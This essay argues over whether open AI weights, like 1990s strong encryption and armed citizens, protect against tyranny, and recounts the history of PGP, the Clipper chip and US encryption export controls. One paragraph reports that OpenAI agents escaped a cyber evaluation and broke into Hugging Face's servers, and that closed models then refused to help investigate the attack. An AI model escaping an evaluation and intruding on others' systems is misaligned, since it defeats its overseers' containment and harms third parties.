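# Encryption and Armed Citizens as Precedents for Open AI Weights

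## Who compares open weights to encryption and guns, and what they claim

Anyone can download open-weight AI models and run them on their own machines. Some defenders of these models claim that free access to them will protect the public against tyranny, meaning rule by people who seize or keep power illegally and suppress opposition by force or surveillance. They cite two precedents. The first is strong encryption, which spread in the 1990s although the United States government tried to restrict it. The second is the armed population, which many American gun owners regard as a standing check on their government. Some opponents accept the comparison to weapons but draw the opposite conclusion.

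### Weights, closed models and compute

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. During training, a developer's computers work through a vast body of text and adjust the numbers step by step until the model predicts the text well. Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can then ask the model questions and get answers. The files vary enormously in size. According to Third Way's *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025), the smallest open models from Microsoft and Google had about 2 billion weights in early 2025, and Meta's largest had 405 billion. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, puts the latest Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot at 2.8 trillion.

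A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes the file containing those weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host. Users send requests over the internet, and the company can log, limit or refuse them, or close a user's account. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses "open source" only for models whose makers also publish the training data and code. Many writers in this dispute, including Third Way, use the term loosely for open weights.

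Compute is the processing capacity a model needs for training and for producing each answer. Training costs far more. Howard (2023) wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, may have cost around $100 million to train. People in the field call the most capable current models the frontier.

### Why it matters who holds the file

Someone who fears a future tyrant has practical reasons to want a copy of a model's weights and not just an account with the company that runs it. They can run the model on their own machine, so no company has a record of their questions that the police could demand. Nobody can take the model back, and no single owner decides what it will answer.

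Two events in 2026 made these worries concrete. In June Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, switched off two closed models for every customer. The Next Web reported that a US export-control order had imposed a nationality rule that the company could not practically enforce on a shared cloud service. One of the two models, Fable, was unavailable for 20 days, according to Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*. In July OpenAI agents escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* reports that Hugging Face first investigated with closed models, but these refused to process the attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines, so the compromised credentials stayed in-house.

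Neither story involved a tyrant, but a ruler with leverage over a handful of companies could order the same shutdown, or the same refusals, for his opponents. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, points out that the power to revoke access comes from a company's contract with its customers, not from the model itself. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, so he sees no single kill switch. He is writing about criminals, but the point would also apply to dissidents. It applies less to a model with 2.8 trillion weights, because whoever downloads it still has to own or rent the machines to run it.

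### The argument in 2023

The political case predates the current dispute. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. About six weeks later, Jeremy Howard of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai expanded this argument into a long attack on a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models.

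Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to guarantee safety is therefore to keep the public away from the model and let them use only a narrow service built on top of it. But people with full access can do far more than people with the narrow service, so if AI becomes very powerful, they will also have far more power. Howard writes that large gaps in power have historically ended in violence and subservience. He also argues that weights are just numbers that people can copy for free, and that thieves and blackmailers will get them out of any company. He thought that limits on compute would fail too, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards to train a model.

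Howard's essay makes two claims, and most later writing on the subject repeats at least one of them. The spread claim is that a technology people can copy cannot be kept from the public. The protection claim is that public possession of the technology restrains those in power. The two claims need different evidence, and Howard doesn't use encryption or guns to support either. For the spread claim, he cites the ease of copying and the success of volunteer computing projects such as Folding@Home. For the protection claim, he cites the Enlightenment, when societies took the risk of giving everyone education and the vote.

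The two claims are also in tension. If nobody can control the weights, a licensing law is unlikely to keep them inside a few companies. Howard's answer is that control would fail selectively, so that governments, organised crime and well-connected people would get the full model while everyone else got the narrow service. That is plausible enough, but it makes his argument about who obeys the law, and it weakens the idea that a few firms would rule the world.

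George Hotz, the founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, was making a similar case at the time. Howard quotes him on a machine for training models at home that would draw as much power as an electric car charger, so as not to arouse suspicion. Quotewise, a quotation site, attributes to him an undated remark that he is less scared of a future in which everyone has AI than of one in which a small "trusted" group has it. He returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism*, an essay on his blog, the singularity is nearer. According to AI Productivity's summary, Hotz thinks that concentrated compute and talent centralise power whoever is in charge, and he does not accuse the heads of the AI companies of bad intentions. His remedies include affordable hardware as well as competing models, which is more than most defenders of open weights ask for and probably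 closer to what the protection claim requires.

### The encryption comparison

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the crypto wars were fought over whether the US government could restrict or weaken public encryption. Officials proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given the government a way to obtain the key. Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency in American policy debates, draws its lesson for AI from this episode.

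Peter Van Valkenburgh argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption that the US government could decrypt, because strong encryption already existed and would keep spreading. Weakened encryption would therefore have restricted only the people who agreed to use it. He thinks the same of AI models whose safety rules stop a defender from examining an attack, and he calls such rules "friendly fire".

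After discussing hackers, Van Valkenburgh turns to tyranny. He describes open AI, strong encryption and permissionless cryptocurrency (networks that anyone can join without approval) as "fronts in the same fight" over whether lawful technology may exist without a point of government control. He concedes that all three will help criminals as well as dissidents. But he reads the American constitution as a bet that people are fallible and that concentrated power is therefore more dangerous than a few criminal syndicates. He does not name a government that encryption held back. He bases his claim about AI on the constitutional principle and uses the Clipper chip as proof that control fails.

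Van Valkenburgh's newsletter also reports an objection that has no counterpart in the history of encryption. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, had said that open models would lead to "full AI communism" because frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, requires enormous capital. Van Valkenburgh replies that the internet also needed fibre, data centres and undersea cables, but its core protocols stayed open because investors earned their money on services and infrastructure. He argues that if usage fees can no longer fund the labs' next training run, somebody else will find a way to fund it.

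A protocol is cheap to write compared with the cables that carry it, whereas an AI developer who releases weights gives away the expensive part. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that programmers can donate their labour to open-source software, but somebody must pay for the hardware and energy used to train a model. He adds that if the complaints about distillation (training one model on another's outputs) are true, the closed companies' money largely funds the open models.

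Third Way, a Washington think tank, draws on encryption for a different purpose, starting with the US government's publication of the Data Encryption Standard in 1977 for anyone to use. Experts trust a cipher only after other experts have tried and failed to break it, which requires publishing it, and Third Way expects open models to benefit from the same scrutiny. It also says that the government has adapted to encryption. The government buys tools to break into phones when it must, and the investigative powers of the FBI and the intelligence agencies "remain robust". Third Way means this to reassure officials, but it should worry anyone who hopes that open weights will restrain them, because if Third Way is right, encryption spread everywhere and the state kept most of its power to investigate. Third Way also considers the comparison imperfect, since a reader can follow the code of an encryption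 program but not the billions of parameters in a language model, which it calls "nearly inscrutable".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, uses encryption as a different kind of model in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. One part of the essay addresses government tyranny by name. Zuckerberg wants every person to have a private AI agent whose contents even Meta cannot see, as with WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service. That would address the worry about records but not the worry about withdrawal, since a private mode on a company's service still depends on the company. He argues more broadly that distributing "superintelligence" widely creates a balance of power in which people check businesses and governments. Yet he also says that police and armed forces in a free society have more weapons than the public and will have more compute too, and that labs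 should give the government early versions of new models. A balance on those terms may well restrain criminals, but it is less clear how it would restrain the government.

### The gun comparison

Open Source Defense, a gun-rights newsletter, draws the parallel with firearms most directly. Americans usually defend technology under the First Amendment, which protects speech, because it gives them a legal argument for telling the government to leave them alone. The newsletter's writers think this defense fits less well as technology becomes more dangerous, citing AI, drones, humanoid robots and biochemical research. They see the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, as based on the premise that the technology is dangerous. In their reading, "dangerous technology should be decentralized" anyway, and the good effects will counteract the bad. They say gun rights are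 winning because their defenders have embraced that argument.

The essay uses "winning" to mean winning in courts and legislatures, which doesn't show whether armed citizens have ever held back a government. It criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, for letting the government interfere with their products when they could sue. Open weights come up only in a reader's comment below the essay, which appears on a gun-rights site. The commenter says that models on local machines are harder to pressure than companies with huge losses. Even here, the claim that wide spread makes a technology hard to control comes from encryption, as the commenter says the crypto wars "were won by being impossible to stop" more than by legal argument.

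The phrase was already in use in 2024, when Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* included a segment headed "A Second Amendment for AI?" Verdon founded the chip company Extropic and promotes effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI faster. Reason describes his aim as an artificial general intelligence that no single corporation or government can control.

In *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025), Katherine Boyle, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, notes that the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 amendments that gives Americans a right to a specific technology. She derives from it a general American right to use technology "as a form of personal expression, leverage, and if necessary, force." Her historical examples, however, show the state as a customer. Lockheed built missiles in Sunnyvale, Stanford's engineers solved problems for the Air Force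 and the intelligence agencies, and the Department of Defense bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965. Boyle wants the technology industry to serve national strength. She does not argue for open weights, and her essay does not support the view that private AI checks the government.

### The letter of July 2026

The dispute became front-page business news in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a public letter.

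The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that news coverage focused on their absence, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Microsoft counted more than 270 as of 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic never joined.

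The letter's signatories compare open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose programs now run much of the internet, rather than to encryption or guns. They argue mostly on commercial grounds, citing cheaper AI, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. They want the government to widen access to compute and avoid "premature restrictions". They warn that leaving critical technology to a few providers would weaken competition and create single points of failure, but they do not mention tyranny. They also acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is the spread claim, which they present as a risk. The number of signatures is evidence that industry opposes restrictions, but it does not support either historical argument.

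### Opponents and a neutral

In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute takes the gun comparison seriously. He recalls the slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun, calls it a principle rather than a policy for reducing harm, and asks the reader to imagine all 8.3 billion people with very big guns. Strategists spent careers on a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and he sees no reason to expect one among billions of players. He also denies that the only choice is between open distribution and concentrated power, arguing that elected governments can regulate access without keeping limitless AI for themselves.

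This last answer will persuade people who trust their government to remain elected and accountable. But the tyranny argument concerns a government that no longer is, and Wroe does not address that case. He does find a weakness in Zuckerberg's position. Wroe says that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his balance-of-power argument, and Zuckerberg's August essay does ask labs to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models. If wide distribution made people safe in general, Zuckerberg would need to explain why biological threats are an exception.

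Comparing AI to weapons other than rifles is even more awkward for defenders of open weights. An essay from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) describes a hypothetical private company with its own nuclear arsenal, whose executives assure the public that they can be trusted. According to the essay, if AI is what Anthropic believes it to be, people now live in that world, and the government wants access. Few people would try to solve that problem by giving every household a warhead. Anyone who calls AI a weapon has to say which weapon, because the argument for private ownership gets weaker as the weapon gets more powerful.

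Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputes the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suspects it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to build and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

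Amodei also fears tyranny, and his first concern is that an authoritarian government could have stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression at home. He says this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the worst model may be one trained in secret for the army and the secret police. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China. If he is right, copies of an older model in private hands do little against a state with a better one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has pointed out a gap in his position, which is that Anthropic sells to the US government and its defence agencies and objects only to capability in the wrong state's hands. Amodei's three measures do not help an American who fears the US government.

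Scott Alexander declines to take a side in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants the defenders' main point, that open weights are the only way a user can truly own an AI, and says they might determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also quotes their adapted gun slogan, that when AI is outlawed only outlaws will have AI. But he expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and he expects the government to panic and ban the models after the first serious harm. He thinks a campaign for a ban now would fail and use up political goodwill, and that a ban would come after that harm anyway, so he would leave the defenders alone and let them try. He estimates that the best open model has trailed the closed frontier by about six months for several years, which would leave some time to prepare for dangers that appear first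 in closed models.

His forecast contradicts the spread claim, or at least its reassuring version. He assumes that a frightened government could end the continued development and release of open weights, regardless of what happened to the copies already on people's disks.

### What has to hold for each claim

The signatories of the letter and Amodei agree that nobody can recall published weights. But the spread claim carries over from encryption only if two other conditions hold. First, people must be able to run the copy on equipment that the authorities cannot easily ration, which is true for the small models and doubtful for the largest. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Second, the supply of new models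 must continue. A good cipher can be used for years, but a model falls behind the frontier within months, and somebody has to pay for another training run to produce each successor.

Many of the companies that make the leading open models are now Chinese. Krikorian observes that most of the makers are outside Washington's reach, which is a good reason to doubt that an American ban would work. But the Chinese government could stop most of them from releasing new versions, so open models are not unstoppable in the way that an encryption program was.

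The protection claim does not follow from the spread claim. It requires, first, that encryption or private guns actually restrained a state that was willing to use force, which is a question for historians. It also requires that whatever restrained the state be present in a file of weights. A good cipher keeps out a strong government about as well as a weak one, while a gun's usefulness depends on how well armed the opponent is. A modest model on a home computer may be enough if models protect people as ciphers do, but if they protect people as guns do, the side with more compute has the advantage. By Zuckerberg's own account, that side includes the police and the army. A security ministry can also download the same open weights as a dissident and run them on ten thousand machines, so proponents need to explain why the weaker party would gain more from them.

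## PGP and the failure of American export controls on encryption, 1991–2000

A home computer can encrypt a message so that no government can decrypt it by guessing the key. American officials therefore spent more than two decades trying to slow the spread of encryption, with some success for much of that time.

### How public-key cryptography works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted letters first had to agree on a secret key, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each person has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which its owner never shares, can decrypt it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how three MIT mathematicians, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman,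 turned the idea into a working system a year later and named it RSA, after their initials.

A toy version of RSA needs only small numbers. Suppose Alice wants to receive secret messages.

1. She picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 1 × 10 = 10.
3. She picks 3 as her public number. She then looks for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.
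4. She publishes 22 and 3, and keeps 7 to herself.

Bob wants to send Alice the number 4, which might stand for a letter. He raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. Alice raises 20 to the power of 7, which gives 1,280,000,000, and divides by 22. The remainder is 4, Bob's message.

An eavesdropper sees 22, 3 and 20. To work out Alice's secret 7, the eavesdropper needs the 10 from the second step, which requires factoring 22 into its two primes. This is easy with 22, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a method that lets an ordinary computer factor their product in any useful time.

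Public-key arithmetic is slow on long messages, so programs such as PGP use it only to send a short random key. They use that key to encrypt the message itself with a faster, symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same key.

### Why longer keys favour the defender

A symmetric key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who knows of no weakness in the cipher has to try the possible keys one by one, and each added bit doubles the number of keys. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could have tried all trillion or so 40-bit keys in about a month, which works out to roughly 420,000 keys a second. The table extends their estimate to longer keys and compares it with an attacker who tries a trillion keys a second.

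| Key length | Possible keys | At the 1992 computer's rate | At a trillion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 month | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5,500 years | 20 hours |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 92 billion years | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

The last figure comes from dividing 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys by 10¹² guesses a second, which gives 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, but that makes little difference. A billion such attackers sharing the work would still need about 11 billion years for the full search, not much less than the age of the universe.

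The longer key takes the user almost no extra computation. A government that doubles its stock of computers can search keys only one bit longer in the same time, and one with a thousand times as many computers can search keys about ten bits longer. A good cipher therefore protects people with little computing power against a government with far more.

The table's figures hold only if the cipher has no design flaw and nobody steals the key from the user's machine. They also apply only to symmetric keys. RSA keys have to be much longer, because factoring a number into primes is far quicker than trying every possible key. A 512-bit RSA key has about 155 digits. According to Kehl and colleagues, attackers in 2015 could crack one in hours.

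### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War almost all cryptography was military, and the US government classed all of it as a munition. According to Diffie and Landau, the State Department licensed munitions exports one at a time, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Approval could take weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, whom a company selling through dealers often didn't know. The Commerce Department had looser rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, and it considered whether foreign firms would sell the same thing anyway, but the State Department could refuse a munitions licence even if the buyer would go elsewhere.

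No American law stopped people from using encryption within the United States. In the 1970s the NSA tried to control cryptography research and failed. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman and his Stanford colleagues might break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyer, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped a committee would recommend legal restraints on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers.

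Export controls were more useful to the government, partly because they also limited encryption at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, but that cost money and made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product. Many companies therefore sold Americans the weak version too, or left encryption out. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography both inside and outside the United States.

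### Zimmermann gives PGP away

Phil Zimmermann was a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, who had spent much of the 1980s working for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. In *The Early Roots of PGP*, he dates the idea for PGP to 1984, when he wanted to protect human rights work overseas and grassroots political groups. He rushed to finish it in 1991 because of a clause that Senator Joe Biden had added to a Senate crime bill that January. The clause stated that communications companies and equipment makers should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages "when appropriately authorized by law". It was not binding and the bill failed, but Zimmermann feared that a binding version would follow.

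Zimmermann gave the program, Pretty Good Privacy, to a couple of friends to distribute. According to Johnson's *The Crypto Wars*, an announcement appeared on 5 June 1991 on Peacenet, a network of political activists, and a few hours later on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Zimmermann dates the upload to the internet to 6 June.

In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann compares spying on paper letters to fishing with a hook and line. The police had to intercept each envelope, steam it open and read the letter, so they did this only when a case seemed to justify the labour. Email allowed them to scan everybody's messages for keywords, which he likens to driftnet fishing. He wanted everyone to encrypt routinely, as everyone puts letters in envelopes, so that a person with something to hide would not stand out. He also thought that wiretapping equipment would outlast the laws that restrained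 its use, because a new government could change the laws overnight. He wanted the program to spread quickly because he thought officials would find it harder to ban something many people already used. Zimmermann revised the essay in 1999, so some of this is hindsight.

The program spread as he had hoped. It was soon available in London and Moscow, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). Volunteer programmers joined in, and they released version 2.0 in ten foreign languages in September 1992, according to Zimmermann's *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021). It ran on home computers, including the Commodore Amiga and the Atari, as Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). So many programmers reworked it that little of his original code survived, he wrote in the preface to a printed edition of the source code, the human-readable text of the program. Robert Morris Sr., who had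 retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had been especially worried about the published source code, because officials expected many other people to learn from it how to write strong encryption software.

Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP. The program had gone only to American sites, but foreigners could download it from them, and officials treated posting software on the internet as an export. He came under criminal investigation for violating the Arms Export Control Act, and a federal grand jury in San Jose heard evidence for more than a year. Meanwhile, he avoided saying that he wanted the program to reach people abroad who needed protection from their governments, because a prosecutor could have used such a statement to prove intent. He believes the investigation made PGP more popular. The government dropped the case in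 early 1996 without giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suggest that a book may have ended the government's investigation of PGP. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners, so a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Books have strong First Amendment protection, and the government never challenged this one. The book's role in ending the investigation is a guess from the timing, but it certainly made the export rules look odd. Phil Karn's case did too. Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing its source code. Officials said he could send the book anywhere but would need a licence for the disk. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

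### The Clipper chip

While Zimmermann was under investigation, the Clinton administration tried to offer the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces the plan to a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it instead, and the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

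The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. It contained a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack with an 80-bit key, which was stronger than most commercial encryption of the time. It also used key escrow, a scheme in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key for the government's use. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Treasury and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the start of each call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could record the call, use the serial number to obtain both halves of the chip's key, and unlock the key for the call without having to break Skipjack.

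The government called the scheme voluntary but had leverage to promote it. It planned to buy Clipper devices in bulk, and it let companies export them freely while refusing licences for other strong encryption. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said in 1994 that he would seek legislation if the public rejected Clipper and the FBI could not wiretap people who used other encryption.

The chip had little support outside the government. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, and in a CNN/Time poll of March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code for which US agents held the keys.

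Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the escrow. The NSA had given him a sample device and agreed that he could publish his results. The receiving chip would not decrypt a message unless the accompanying block of data, which the police needed, passed a check. But the check was only 16 bits long, so with about 65,000 tries a computer could find a false block that passed. A user could then have the full strength of Skipjack while sending nothing the police could use. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

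NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, points out that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages. Exploiting it also took about 28 minutes, too long for the start of a phone call. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would more likely buy a device without escrow or encrypt the message twice. NIST described the flaw fairly, but it also conceded most of Leahy's point.

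Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" to the chip. Blaze gives it less credit, and he is probably right. He thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because a central store of keys would have attracted thieves and because Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing. From 1994 the administration proposed versions without a chip, in which private companies would hold the keys and software makers would get easier export licences in return. These also failed, which supports Blaze's view. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it as probably ineffective and a threat to privacy and trade.

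### Weak encryption for export

Software companies needed products they could sell abroad in the meantime. In 1992 they obtained quick approval for products that used keys of up to 40 bits and either of two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security. A 40-bit key would stop a casual snoop but not an intelligence agency. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus sold separate foreign versions of their products with weak encryption or none.

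The deal still had a drawback for the NSA. Its interception equipment had to filter out messages not worth recording in a fraction of a second, and Diffie and Landau note that even weak encryption would have made this difficult if enough people had used it. The agency could treat encryption as a sign that a message was interesting while few messages were encrypted, but if very many had been, recording them all would have filled its disks.

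The export rules led engineers to add weak encryption settings, which they left in place for more than a decade after anyone needed them. In March 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make some browsers on Apple and Android devices fall back to 512-bit export keys, crack them and steal passwords. They named the attack FREAK. Two months later, a second team described a similar attack, Logjam.

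### The end of the controls

The government retreated in stages, which Kehl and colleagues describe in detail. On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore, who had championed Clipper, announced that commercial encryption would no longer count as a munition. Six weeks later an executive order moved control of its export to the Commerce Department. Companies still needed licences, and the administration still hoped to allow exports of stronger encryption in exchange for key escrow. Some of the State Department's licensing staff also moved to Commerce, and Diffie and Landau say this gave the impression that little would change.

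In September 1998 Gore allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys without a licence, and stopped requiring them to have a plan for recovering the keys. He also eased the rules on stronger encryption for banking and health records. Meanwhile a majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on retail encryption products of any key length. The new regulations appeared in January 2000. Some limits remained, including on sales to sanctioned countries and foreign armies, but anyone could now publish encryption source code online, which ended the legal doubt about PGP.

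### Why the controls failed

Defenders of open weights usually emphasise copying, which explains well why nobody could recall PGP. One engineer wrote it, volunteers maintained it, it ran on home computers, and by the time Customs agents asked about it, copies existed on several continents. But copying does not explain why the government gave up its controls on everything else. More than eight years passed between PGP's release and the new regulations, and for most of that time the controls kept weakening ordinary products. In the late 1990s, according to the cr.yp.to blog's *The sins of the 90s* (2024), 95 percent of encrypted connections to websites were still limited to 512-bit RSA keys.

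This also complicates Coin Center's argument that weakened encryption could restrict only those who agreed to use it. Most people never agreed to use it but simply used whatever encryption came with their software, which the export rules had helped shape. They had to wait for the law to change unless they wanted strong encryption badly enough to get PGP.

Foreign supply is a stronger explanation for the change in the law. A George Washington University study of June 1999 counted over 500 foreign companies that made or sold encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and found that their products were on average as good as American ones. The count doesn't measure how many people bought from these companies, but the controls were hard to defend when a foreign buyer whom Washington turned away could go to a competitor. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the controls would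 cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests the forecast was uncertain, but members of Congress could understand the argument. American companies had few foreign customers to lose in 1950, but by 2000 most of their potential customers were abroad. The controls might have lasted longer if American allies had also adopted key escrow, but they declined to do so in 1997.

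Litigation probably contributed less. Karn lost in the lower court, and similar suits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, over whether code counts as speech, ended late and with mixed results. No court struck down the whole system, but the lawsuits made the controls legally less secure. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had observed in 1994 that vague rules suited the government because they made people afraid to publish what they had every right to publish.

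That leaves commercial demand. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, argues that the Clinton administration wanted American companies to dominate a commercial internet, which required confidential messages and proof of identity. Public-key cryptography provides both. In 1996, the Commerce Department predicted that electronic commerce would be worth close to $1.4 trillion by 2003. Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, credits the activists but stresses that powerful technology companies wanted the same thing. Kehl and colleagues likewise believe that businesses such as Amazon and eBay depended on secure transactions.

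Bernstein doubts that online commerce needed strong encryption. On his cr.yp.to blog he points out that Amazon's revenue grew from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force and most web encryption was weak. Shoppers came for the prices and delivery. His figures are good evidence against the claim that online shopping would have been impossible without liberalization, but they don't show that commerce was politically unimportant, since companies lobbied for strong encryption whether or not their customers would have noticed the difference.

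The need for secure payments alone cannot explain the outcome either. The government had long treated financial software more leniently, and in 1998 it tried to satisfy banks and health companies while keeping limits on general-purpose products. The compromise lasted about a year. In August 1999 an advisory committee on encryption told the president that mass-market products were hard to control once companies could export them to even a few sectors, and recommended allowing 128-bit keys in them. Business interests and the ease of copying together undermined the limits, because officials could not confine strong encryption to the industries they had chosen.

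Whittaker offers another explanation, though she admits she has no hard proof. She suspects that police and intelligence agencies accepted strong encryption because they could get so much data from companies instead. If so, the controls ended partly because the government had less need of them.

The crypto wars therefore support a limited version of the spread claim. Once a small program that runs on cheap machines is public, a government cannot take it back from people who are determined to use it. One country also cannot keep a product from the world if dozens of others sell it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes much the same point about unilateral restrictions on AI models. But the American government slowed the spread of strong encryption to ordinary users for most of a decade without ever banning its use at home, so the commenter on Open Source Defense was wrong to think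 that encryption won because nobody could stop it. The government gave up after companies, voters and a majority of the House had turned against the policy, and one that could ignore all three might have kept the controls for longer.

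## State surveillance after encryption became free to use

If the protection claim is right, governments should have found it harder to watch people once the American export controls ended in January 2000. Surveillance did become harder in some respects, but mainly after 2013, when large companies began to encrypt customers' messages automatically. By then governments had other ways to find out what people said and to whom.

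### "Privacy for encryption"

Whittaker argues that the legacy of the crypto wars was "to trade privacy for encryption". Activists won the right to use strong encryption, but companies decided where to apply it. Whittaker says that companies were quick to protect payments, but that the large email providers left PGP out of their standard services.

When a shopper types a card number into a website, the browser encrypts it and the shop's computer decrypts it. The shop can read everything the customer typed, but a thief watching the line cannot. PGP offered end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. A shopper worried only about thieves doesn't need this, but it protects someone worried about a government that can order the company to hand over its records.

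Whittaker relies on Matthew Crain's book *Profit over Privacy* to explain why companies kept so many records. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as the way to fund it and set no limits on what companies could collect about their users. Advertisers wanted to know whom they were reaching, so companies had a reason to record as much as they could. Whittaker says officials could have chosen subscriptions or public funding, and that government advisers had warned them about the harm to privacy.

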